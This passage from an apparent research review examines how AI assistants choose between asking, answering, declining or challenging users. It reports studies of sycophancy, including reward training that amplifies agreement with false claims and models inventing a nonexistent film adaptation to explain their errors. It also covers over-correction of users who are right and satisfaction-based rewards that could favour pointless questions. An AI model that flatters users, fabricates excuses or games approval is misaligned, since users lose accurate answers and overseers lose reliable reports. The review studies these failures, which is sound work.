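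The second row is the most surprising. Someone who switches after every failure learns badly alone, because they abandon good options after one piece of bad luck. With the right assistant, they did almost as well as the best unassisted learner. Their choices reveal exactly what happened in the previous round, so the assistant can remember the results for them. Similarly, a student who closes every useless message at once may be easier to help than one who reads them all.

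In a variant where the assistant could act before the person did, it learned to try the options on the person's behalf first, then let the person choose for a while, and finally stick with the option they seemed to prefer. A writing assistant could similarly use all four intervention types early in the term, before giving much weight to what the student requests. But Chan and colleagues' assistants knew how each simulated person learned, and an assistant trained for the wrong kind of learner often did harm. Nobody knows which of these learning strategies, if any, describes how a student learns.

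An assistant also has to distinguish what the user has learned from what it has supplied. Buçinca and colleagues' policies tracked how much a participant knew about each concept, so in principle they could adapt as people improved. But the researchers calculated this from all earlier answers on the concept, including those given with help. In the first study, someone who blindly followed every recommendation would have been right on three out of four assisted questions, which is above the 60% cut-off for knowing a concept. Similarly, an assistant that counted pasted corrections as understanding would conclude that the student had mastered correlation and cause, and might stop asking about them. It would do better to judge understanding only from sentences the student wrote without help.

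## Training models to ask or to answer

Buçinca and colleagues' policies chose which kind of help to give, and the researchers had prepared the content in advance. A language model chooses the kind of help and its content together, because the text it generates can be an answer, a question or a refusal. By default, it nearly always answers. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) gave six models 1,832 real Google queries, 58.5% of which have more than one possible meaning. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 3% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all six, but the tendency to answer comes from how developers score replies during training.

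### Why a model guesses when raters score its next reply

Suppose the student asks, "Which test should I use to compare these two sets of marks?" The right test depends on whether both sets come from the same classmates, which the draft doesn't make clear. The assistant is right 60% of the time if it guesses and 95% of the time if it asks first.

A rater who sees only the next reply might give 1 to a correct answer, 0 to a wrong one and 0.3 to a sensible question, since the question doesn't help the student yet. If guesses are right 60% of the time, guessing scores 0.6 on average and asking scores 0.3, so training makes the model guess. A rater who sees the whole exchange can also credit the question for the better answer that the student's reply makes possible. If that answer is right 95% of the time and the rater deducts 0.1 for the student's trouble, asking scores 0.85 on average, while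 guessing still scores 0.6. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) mentions the scoring of single replies as a possible reason why language models ask much less than people do.

The *value of information* of a question measures that credit. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it as

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max_y E(U(y) | h),

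where h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's reply, y is what the assistant then produces and U(y) is its value to the user. The first term is the best the assistant can expect to do after hearing the reply, averaged over possible replies, and the second is the best it can expect to do now. For the student's question the value is 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35. If no reply could change which test the assistant recommends, the two terms are equal and the question is worth nothing, however vague the request.

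### Scoring what happens later

CollabLLM, which Wu, Galley and colleagues published in 2025, rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. A second model simulates that conversation by playing the user. The reward combines how well the task went with how efficient and engaging the conversation was, so a question that leads to a good document can outscore a hasty draft. In the same year, Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated several users who meant different things by the same ambiguous request. They trained a model to prefer the question whose answers best helped it work out what each user meant.

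Both approaches fix the trade-off between effort and accuracy during training, even though a question is more of a nuisance in a voice call than in a chat window. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-Play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets the trade-off in the prompt instead. One model plays the user and another plays the assistant, which can guess, cover several meanings in one reply, or ask. The prompt gives a penalty for each question and each word, and the reward is accuracy minus the total penalty. The trained assistant's behaviour changed predictably with the penalties, including values not used in training. For the student's request, an ideal policy of this kind would ask when the penalty for a question is below 0.35 and guess when it is higher.

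### Learning what to ask under a limit

M R and colleagues chose image generation as their task because they could measure exactly what a request left out. They split each detailed description of a photograph into separate details, such as the colour of a car, and hid 1 to 15 of them. Another model turned the remaining details into a short request. The assistant, a version of the small open model Qwen3-8B, could ask one question per hidden detail. A simulated user with the full description answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description, and a judge model checked which hidden details it contained.

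The reward was the share of hidden details recovered, so 6 out of 8 would score 0.75. The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and training reinforced the better ones, as with ProActor. The reward included no penalty for asking, so a wasted question did harm only by using up one of a limited number of questions.

With simulated users who answered every question, training raised the share of details the model recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without asking any questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% of the details and the trained one 13.6%, so training improved the model's questions, not its guesses. Each question recovered an average of about 0.13 of a detail before training and 0.65 after.

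M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study in October 2026 with 76 people. Each person tried to reproduce six photographs, three with each model, by writing a prompt and answering as many questions as they liked, up to 15.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the dialogue | 195 | 267 |
| Duration | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
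| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model's dialogues improved the image about twice as much and took less time. Both image improvements were small on a scale where identical images score 1. People answered 43% fewer questions but read and wrote 37% more words, because a limit on the number of questions leads the model to put more into each one.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentRL*, discourage such bundling directly. Their assistant asks questions before a research agent spends perhaps half an hour on a report. They expanded 50 sample tasks into 2,347 dialogue turns, each with a list of things the user might want but hasn't mentioned. The reward for a question is

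R = 2 · (similarity to the closest item on the list) + (1 for one question, 0.5 for two, 0 for more).

If the question is repetitive or irrelevant, a penalty replaces the first term. A question with a similarity of 0.7 earns 2.4 if it is asked alone and 1.9 if it is asked with a second one. Scoring each question separately gives the model quick feedback, but a question can resemble an item on the list without improving the report. However, Luo and colleagues find that the reports also improved.

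Neither project taught a model when to stop asking questions. Luo and colleagues fixed the number of turns, and in the study with people, M R and colleagues' assistant kept asking until the person wanted to stop. In simulations where the assistant could decide when to stop, it stopped too early, and the share of details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower.

### Copying an expert or learning from the result

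Khebour and Krishnaswamy studied when an assistant should stop asking questions, in a setting where they could calculate the right number. For example, a customer in a virtual shop mentions "that jacket" when several jackets are in view. The assistant has a list of the items the customer could mean. It can ask up to three questions about attributes such as brand, price or position, or name an item and finish. A correct item earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and each question loses 0.1. With four equally likely jackets, guessing scores an average of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, while asking two questions that identify the jacket scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

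For imitation learning, an oracle that knew the intended item identified the questions that would single it out fastest, and the model learned to copy the oracle's choices. Three reinforcement-learning methods then started from this model and learned only from the rewards. GRPO compares several attempts at the same dialogue and gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. ArCHer adds a component that estimates the value of each turn. BACE, Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, leaves the imitation-trained model unchanged and trains only a small chooser that picks between the model's proposed question and its proposed answer.

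The untrained model earned an average reward of 0.486, less than the 0.584 for never asking, because most of its questions were offers of further help. Imitation raised the average reward to 0.938, while BACE reached 0.940 and ArCHer 0.918. The differences are larger in the few dialogues that need several questions. The table shows how often each method named the right item after exactly as many questions as the oracle asked.

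| Method | Two questions needed (184 dialogues) | Three or more needed, or unresolvable (48 dialogues) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| GRPO | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| BACE | 85.3% | 56.2% |

GRPO and ArCHer made the imitation-trained model worse at dialogues where it is hard to know when to stop asking. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning used only about 11,000 real training dialogues, of which two-thirds need no question and only 162 need exactly three. Imitation training also used 18,600 synthetic dialogues, all of which need at least one question. GRPO makes the problem worse by giving a redundant question in a successful dialogue as much credit as a useful one.

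BACE's advantage over imitation in the last column is four dialogues out of 48. In more than 99% of its decisions, BACE followed a simple rule that a designer could have written by hand, asking as long as more than one item remained possible. The student's request about a statistical test comes with no list of possible meanings, so an assistant would first have to work out what the student might mean.

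Imitation is a good choice when an expert can say how many questions a situation needs. However, a model trained this way doesn't adjust when the penalty for asking changes. If each question carried a penalty of 1.1, guessing between two jackets would be better than asking, but the model would still ask. Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert, only a way to check whether the result was right.

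### Ambiguity, ignorance and declining to answer

In the shop, the assistant can always use the customer's reply, but with factual questions it often can't. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that can name both actors should ask which film the user means, but asking gains nothing if the model can name only one, because it would have no answer if the user chose the other film.

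Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish *world ambiguity*, the number of correct answers across all meanings of a question, from *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers the model can give. The model should decline if it can give none, answer if it can give one, and ask if it can give several.

Ambiguous wording may also not affect the answer. If the student asks whether "the average" in the draft is correct, they could mean the mean or the median, but if both are 67 the assistant can say yes. It can sometimes cover two meanings in one sentence, which takes the user less effort than reading and answering a question. Under the rule for a single available answer, the assistant should also state what it assumed. The name "Sterling Holloway" alone would mislead a user who meant the 2016 film, so the assistant should add "in the 1967 film".

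Finding out which answers a model can give is harder. Tang and colleagues have the model list possible answers and write a more specific question for each one. They keep an answer only if the model reliably gives it again when asked that question. In their tests, this method was the best overall at choosing between answering, asking and declining, but it can't detect factual errors that the model makes consistently.

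Other methods use disagreement among answers as a sign that a request needs clarification. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has several models answer the same request, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If five models split three to two, the entropy is 0.67 with natural logarithms, above the 0.45 threshold for needing clarification. If all five agree, the entropy is 0. A reasoning model separately judges whether the request lacks essential information, and another model settles any conflict between that judgment and the entropy result. The method produces these labels without human annotators and uses them for training, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

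Models' answers can also differ because some are factually wrong, and then asking the user a question won't help. CLAIM's extra checks may catch some of these cases, but the model it trains can only answer or ask, so it has no suitable response when it lacks the knowledge.

Baan and colleagues tried to separate the two causes without training. They sampled ten replies from a model, put them in its prompt and told it to ask if the replies reflected different meanings, decline if they contradicted each other on facts, and otherwise answer. With the best prompt for each model, accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points, partly because the calculation leaves out the questions a model declined. The models were still poor at recognizing ambiguity. Depending on the model, 55% to 64% of the queries on which it asked were ambiguous, close to the 58.5% in the whole set. Some models explained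 their own errors by inventing an ambiguity, such as a film adaptation that doesn't exist.

A model also needs a reason to decline. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than "I don't know". Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a reward that depends on a required level of confidence τ:

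R = 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one, 0 for declining.

An answer with probability p of being right is worth p − τ on average, so the model should answer only if p is above τ. Asking can be valued on the same scale, with a penalty for the question. Suppose τ is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.1. For the student's statistical test, guessing is worth 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15, declining is worth 0 and asking is worth 0.95 − 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.10, so the assistant should ask. If it were so weak at statistics that even a clear reply would raise its accuracy only to 70%, it should decline at once.

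Terven and colleagues found no consistent gain from training Qwen3-14B with this reward. They did better with a separate selector, which learned to judge whether the original model's answers were correct and showed only those it was confident about. On one set of trivia questions, the selector answered 30.9%, compared with 20.2% for a simpler confidence filter, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. Out of every 100 questions, the system therefore got about 26 right instead of 16, with between four and five wrong in both cases. On a second set of questions, the selector scored worse than never answering. As with BACE, training a separate component to choose worked better than retraining the model that writes the responses, though both studies had small training budgets.

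### Budgets for interruption

A developer can also limit an assistant's questions without retraining the model. In October 2026, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested this in *Ask Less, Ask Better* with eight models, from Llama 3.3 to GPT-6 Astra, on customer-service and shopping tasks. The limit, called an *interruption budget* N, is the largest number of optional questions the assistant may ask in one session. Questions that company policy requires, such as a check of the customer's identity, don't count toward it.

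To measure the burden on the user, they define the attention cost of a session as

A = Σ [ 1 + κ₁ · e(q) + κ₂ · w(q) ],

where the sum runs over all optional questions q and the researchers set both weights κ to 1. The reading effort is e(q) = 1 − r/20, where r is a judge model's rating of how easy the question is to understand and answer, from 0 to 20. The avoidability is w(q) = 1 − v/10, where v is the judge's rating of the question's value, from 0 to 10. A question gets a high value only if its answer is missing from the conversation, the assistant can't look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it. Each question therefore costs between 1 and 3.

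A session with the student might contain the following three questions, with invented ratings.

| Question | r | v | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did your survey record who has a job?" | 18 | 9 | 1 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 1.20 |
| "What is your report about?" | 19 | 1 | 1 + 0.05 + 0.90 = 1.95 |
| A long message about the word limit, the style of graph and the software | 8 | 7 | 1 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 1.90 |

The session's penalty is 5.05. Although the second question is the easiest to read, it has the largest penalty because the assistant can see the draft. With a budget of one question, the session's penalty falls to 1.20 if the assistant asks about jobs. If it asks what the report is about, the penalty is 1.95 and it learns nothing.

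Whether the other two questions are worth asking depends on how much the student minds them. Zhang and colleagues subtract λA from the task reward, where λ is the reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of A. If the report scores 0.70 after all three questions and 0.62 after only the first, the two sessions are equally good when λ = 0.08/3.85, or about 0.02. If λ is higher for this student, the session with the budget is better.

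In the experiment, limits of one to three questions cut attention cost by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task reward.

| Budget | Reduction in attention cost | Reward lost, in points out of 100 | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

The last column better shows what a question budget loses. Models earned about 35 points without asking questions and 49 with unlimited questions, so asking added only about 14 points. A budget of one question loses half of that gain. A budget of three is easier to defend, since questions after the third earned about half as much reward per unit of cost as the average question.

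A firm limit was much more effective than telling the models to ask sparingly, which cut the cost by only 16%. Models also differed greatly in how much they gained from asking. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Zhang and colleagues reduced the cost under a limit by a further 13% by having the model check each question against a record of what the user had already said. Without that record, the model discarded good questions along with bad ones.

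These savings depend on the task. In research tasks where the user had up to 20 clues, budgets of one to eight questions cut the cost by only 16% on average. In the shopping tasks, even models that could ask unlimited questions discovered just 31% of what the shopper wanted, so the questions they failed to ask were a bigger problem than the unnecessary ones.

All the users were simulated and gave details only when asked, which makes questions more valuable than they would be with users who volunteer information. Two human annotators compared pairs of transcripts with the same number of questions and, excluding ties, judged the one with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. However, they were reading conversations they hadn't taken part in, and the formula assigns a question the same attention cost whether the user is idle or in mid-sentence.

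### What people do after answering a question

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether being asked a question changes how carefully people read the answer, which simulated users don't show. In November 2026, 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Every decision came with three fixed requirements. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed those preferences. For the other half, it answered at once, using preferences that the software picked at random.

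The researchers prepared all the answers in advance. In both groups, one of the three answers met every requirement and the other two each broke one. For example, a participant needed a lock installed within a week and told the assistant they would rather install it themselves. The answer recommended a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find each error by comparing the answer with the on-screen list of requirements.

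| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Time spent evaluating it | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Answers with an error accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

All these differences are statistically significant. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 for incorrect ones, so people became more accepting in general rather than better at telling the two apart. General trust in the assistant did not change significantly. Participants who had answered questions also identified fewer errors in writing (30% compared with 38%), but that difference could be due to chance.

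Participants missed errors most often in the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about, where they accepted 60% of the faulty answers and identified 23% of the errors. When the error was in the part the assistant had not asked about, they accepted 43% and identified 37%. People who had discussed how to install the lock may have regarded installation as settled.

The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer. Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, since fewer people had to request a change to suit their taste. Zheng and colleagues also gave both groups the same number of errors, whereas good questions should normally reduce errors. People who were asked questions accepted 52% of the faulty answers, compared with 39% in the other group. At those rates, questions would have to cut the number of faulty answers by a quarter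 just to keep the number of accepted errors the same.

This is a serious problem for a reward based on satisfaction. In the experiment, two out of three answers were wrong in both groups, yet satisfaction was higher after questions. A model trained on those ratings would learn to ask even if asking didn't improve its answers. Counting answers accepted unchanged as successes would have the same effect, because their share rose from 46% to 60% overall. Zhang and colleagues' attention cost would penalize pointless questions, but participants rated these questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, and a judge might well find them useful too.

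A safer reward checks the finished answer against what the user needed, but the check has to cover the whole request. M R and colleagues reward the assistant only for details it recovers by asking, assuming that it preserves the details already in the request. Under that reward, the answer about the smart lock would earn the maximum score even though it breaks the deadline, because it follows the preference the user revealed and the deadline was in the original request. Participants in M R and colleagues' study also never saw the description the assistant wrote, so the study could not show whether questions made people less careful.

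### OpenAI's written rule

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Under its 2025 versions, the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking for more information. If a request is easy and only slightly ambiguous, it should usually make an informed guess, state its assumptions and perhaps add a follow-up question. If a request is difficult or a mistake would have serious consequences, it should confirm the important details first or give a more cautious answer.

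In principle this is the same comparison as the value of information, but the rule requires more flexibility than most of the trained policies have. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's reward treats every wrong item as equally bad, so their assistant can't become more careful when the stakes rise. The models of Berant and colleagues and of Terven and colleagues could in principle adjust, because the prompt contains the penalty for asking a question or the required confidence. The rule also allows the assistant to guess and state its assumption in the same reply, which CLAIM and the assistant in the virtual shop can't do. For the student's request, that reply might be, "If these are different classmates, use an unpaired t-test." The student can see at once whether the assumption is right, without first answering a question.

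Anyone can read and criticize a written rule, but writing it down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on 920 prompts covering 46 statements from a 2025 version of the Model Spec. When GPT-4.1 graded its own replies, it marked about three-quarters as compliant. It also made grading mistakes, such as marking CPR instructions as a violation of the rule on preventing imminent harm.

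Confirming details first is sensible when a mistake would have serious consequences, but Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that it may also make the user check less carefully just when checking matters most. After the user replies, the assistant could therefore also compare its answer with every requirement in the original request and point out any it could not confirm.

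## Deciding when to challenge the user

Comparing an answer with the user's requirements can catch the assistant's mistakes, but pointing out the user's mistakes means contradicting someone who may not have asked for the assistant's opinion.

### Evidence, stakes and timing

A challenge needs evidence that the user is wrong or has overlooked something, stakes that justify the friction, and a moment when the user can use the objection. One way to combine these is to challenge only if

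q · u · B > (1 − q) · C + F,

where q is the probability that the user is wrong, u is the probability that they can use the objection now, and B is the benefit of correcting the mistake. C is the harm of objecting when they are right, and F is the effort of reading any objection.

Suppose q is 0.9, B is 1 and C is 0.5 for the student's claim that sleeping more raises marks. When the student has just finished the section, u might be 0.7 and F 0.1. The left side is then 0.63 and the right side 0.15, so the assistant should challenge. In the middle of a paragraph, u might be 0.2 and F 0.2. The left side falls to 0.18 and the right side rises to 0.25, so the assistant should wait. If the claim is in a private note where a mistake hardly matters, and B is therefore only 0.1, an objection isn't worth making at either moment.

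How hard q is to estimate depends on what the assistant is challenging. In a *factual correction*, the assistant contests a claim that a source can often settle, as when SpotMe corrected a figure visible in the chart. q is harder to estimate when the assistant is *questioning a plan*. Whether the student should survey another 50 classmates depends on the deadline and how much the mark matters to the student, so the assistant can seldom be sure the plan is a mistake. It can still point out what the plan assumes, such as that classmates will reply within a week.

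*Cognitive forcing* makes people think for themselves before they receive or accept help. For example, an assistant might ask a student what else could explain a pattern in a survey. The assistant can do this without evidence of a mistake, but every student has to make the effort, including those who have already considered other explanations.

Even a warranted correction can fail if it is too polite. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this by placing false statements, in five languages, in requests from students looking for study resources and professors looking for papers. Seven models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies, often only indirectly, for example by calling the statement an oversimplification. In 29.4% of all replies they mixed pushback with affirmation, and the affirmation usually came first. An experiment with 300 people suggests that such replies can leave the misconception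 in place. If the assistant writes "Great point, and you could also mention paid work", the student will probably keep the word "raises".

Some people don't want an objection. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions of ChatGPT and found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation. But one user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT fed the anxiety by supplying illness statistics without question. An assistant can acknowledge that someone is upset without agreeing with what they want to do.

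### Making people think first

According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to a judgement before they see an AI's recommendation reduces overreliance more dependably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But the summary also reports that three interventions of this kind did not reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those low in need for cognition.

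The choice of question may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first looked for assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The group that only looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the group that only considered a changed step accepted the most.

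That was the only significant difference in overreliance, so the study doesn't show that either question was better than no question. In the raw figures, the group that looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback overall, but after statistical adjustment its odds of accurate feedback were less than half those of the group with no question. Participants rated the combination of both questions most helpful, although it had no detectable advantage.

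A prompt to think first can annoy users who have already done so. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, therefore made the chatbot's help depend on the writer's progress. In their experiment, 398 people wrote an essay about the four-day working week and then judged eight AI-written passages without AI help. One group's chatbot would discuss the essay from the start but would write text only once the user's draft contained a position and at least one supporting claim.

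This group spent longer writing and less time judging the passages than people who had an ordinary chatbot, but total time did not differ significantly. Another group had a chatbot that unlocked after the same delays, whatever they had written. They sent fewer prompts and took longer to judge the passages, but were about as good at spotting errors. Tying the delay to people's own writing may therefore help more than just making them wait. However, the advantage was mainly in speed, and Su and colleagues recruited the delay group later instead of randomizing it with the others.

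Whether to challenge the user also depends on how much time they have. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a language model helped people think critically when they were short of time, but could impair their critical thinking when they had enough. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) suggests asking "what are your initial thoughts before I help?" An assistant could reasonably ask this in the first week of an assignment, but the question would be irritating an hour before the deadline.

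### Agreement that isn't warranted

*Sycophancy* is agreement that the evidence doesn't warrant. A sycophantic assistant fails to challenge the user when it should, and the opposite failure is to challenge a user who is right. Suppose the student makes 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and the assistant challenges 20% of claims whether or not they are right.

| | Assistant agrees | Assistant challenges |
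|---|---|---|
| User is right (80 claims) | Warranted agreement: 64 | Over-correction: 16 |
| User is wrong (20 claims) | Sycophancy: 16 | Warranted challenge: 4 |

The assistant challenges exactly as often as the student is wrong, but it makes 32 errors, compared with 20 if it never challenged anything. A better assistant might challenge 80% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones, which gives 24 challenges and 12 errors. With a weaker student who is wrong 60 times, the same assistant would challenge 52 claims and make 16 errors. Limiting it to 24 challenges would leave at least 36 of this student's mistakes unchallenged, so no fixed rate can be right for both students.

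Training on raters' preferences can push a model towards sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this happens in an idealized version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from those preferences. After training, the model gives reply y to request x with probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

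where π₀ is the model before this training, r is the learned reward and β is how strongly training pursues it. Suppose that raters prefer a reply that agrees with a false claim over one that corrects it 62% of the time. By the logistic formula for raters' choices, agreement then earns about 0.5 more reward. A model that agreed with the claim 40% of the time before training would agree 64% of the time with β = 2 and 83% with β = 4. Training thus turns a modest bias among raters into a strong one in the model. A model that was almost certain to correct the claim would change much less, from 1% agreement to about 3% with β = 2.

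Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia measured how common this bias is in public reward models. They took questions for which the user had suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's, and used the reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Correction scored higher on average for most questions, but agreement scored higher for roughly 30 to 40%. When they generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest. Approval-based reward therefore favours agreement often enough to do harm.

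They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example, 0.5 is the smallest penalty that would bring agreement back to 40%. This would stop training from making the model more sycophantic, but would not remove the sycophancy it started with. The developer would also need to know during training when the user is wrong and whether a reply agrees with them. The researchers derived the penalty mathematically and have not yet trained a model with it.

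Seeking approval may not fully explain sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, telling them either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim swayed the models about equally in both cases. The same claim had more influence when it appeared to come from an expert or a reference work. Rewarding approval in training could still be a cause, since a model might learn to defer that way and keep the habit when no approval is at stake. But the results suggest that sycophancy is tied to a useful ability to revise answers in response to new information.

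### What people prefer and what helps them

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) reports five preregistered studies of personal advice with 3,075 people in total. The studies used versions of GPT-4o that affirmed the user's view, gave several perspectives without taking sides, or questioned the view and offered counterarguments. Only two studies included the third version.

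In the longer of the two, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no AI. The people with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where easy agreement could do harm. Those given the affirming version felt more understood than those given the neutral or challenging version, found the AI more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice.

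Yet people with the affirming version were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). Their preference for advice from friends and family over the AI was also 0.37 points smaller. Both effects are about 0.2 standard deviations. The affirming version didn't significantly change how much time people spent with others, and emotional well-being didn't differ among the three versions.

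In the other study, 500 people had a short conversation with each version, without labels and in random order, and then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the affirming version. The published test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% chose the other two. People who chose the affirming version were more likely to say it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they said they chose a version because it gave the most useful advice.

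These studies provide stronger evidence against constant affirmation than for challenging the user. Most of the differences they report are between the affirming and neutral versions, and their main results do not show whether people who used the challenging version made better decisions.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Naveed and Fain tested each version's accuracy on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. They also randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 to get feedback from one on two emails.

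| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective | Improvement in emails (0 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

The ratings come from the policy discussions and use a five-point scale. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than every other version, and trusted it less than the version with no special instructions. Naveed and Fain call this the *accuracy-approval gap*, but point out that they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. The policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, had no agreed answer, so the ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The objective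 version may also have sounded colder.

The study also did not find that the objective version helped people more. Final email quality was about the same with all four versions, and the estimated difference between the objective version and the one with no special instructions was 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). People changed their opinions about equally often with every version. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the version with no special instructions. Whether that was useful or harmful depends on whether they were overconfident.

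The experiment by Zheng and colleagues still shows the clearest gap between ratings and benefit, since people who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied but accepted more faulty answers. However, users don't always rate agreement more highly. Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions did not get significantly higher ratings than the version with no special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time. Some Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study found ChatGPT's praise irritating, and one who had deliberately proposed weak business ideas complained that it endorsed them all.

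### Objecting when the user is right

A model can learn to agree or disagree with users without learning to tell whether they are right. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses training examples in which the user gives the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirms it. Models trained on these examples also confirm wrong answers. Training only on examples in which the user is wrong could instead teach a model to reject correct answers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) therefore includes two users for each training question, one who believes the right answer and one who believes a wrong one, so a model that always disagrees is correct only half the time.

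An assistant that challenges users also has to know when to back down. If it objects to "raises" and the student replies that the analysis already accounts for paid work, the assistant should reconsider, but a reply of just "I don't think so" gives it no new reason to. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small open models in both kinds of situation. When a user disputed a correct answer without giving evidence, the models abandoned it 17 to 74% of the time on average. When they had answered wrongly and received a reference note with evidence, they corrected themselves 54 to 64% of the time.

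Training one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, to withstand pressure on a fact-checking dataset made it abandon correct answers less often, by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected its mistakes also fell, by 53.7 points. Training it both to withstand pressure and to correct itself worked better. On questions about obscure people and things, the same model's rate of abandoning correct answers fell by 46.9 points, and its rate of correcting itself rose by 13.5 points. But in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, joint training failed to improve both rates.

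Larger models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. By that measure, Opus 5 is much less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though some of the suggestions were correct. Instructions that warned models only about deferring to the user also made them less likely to accept information from reliable sources.

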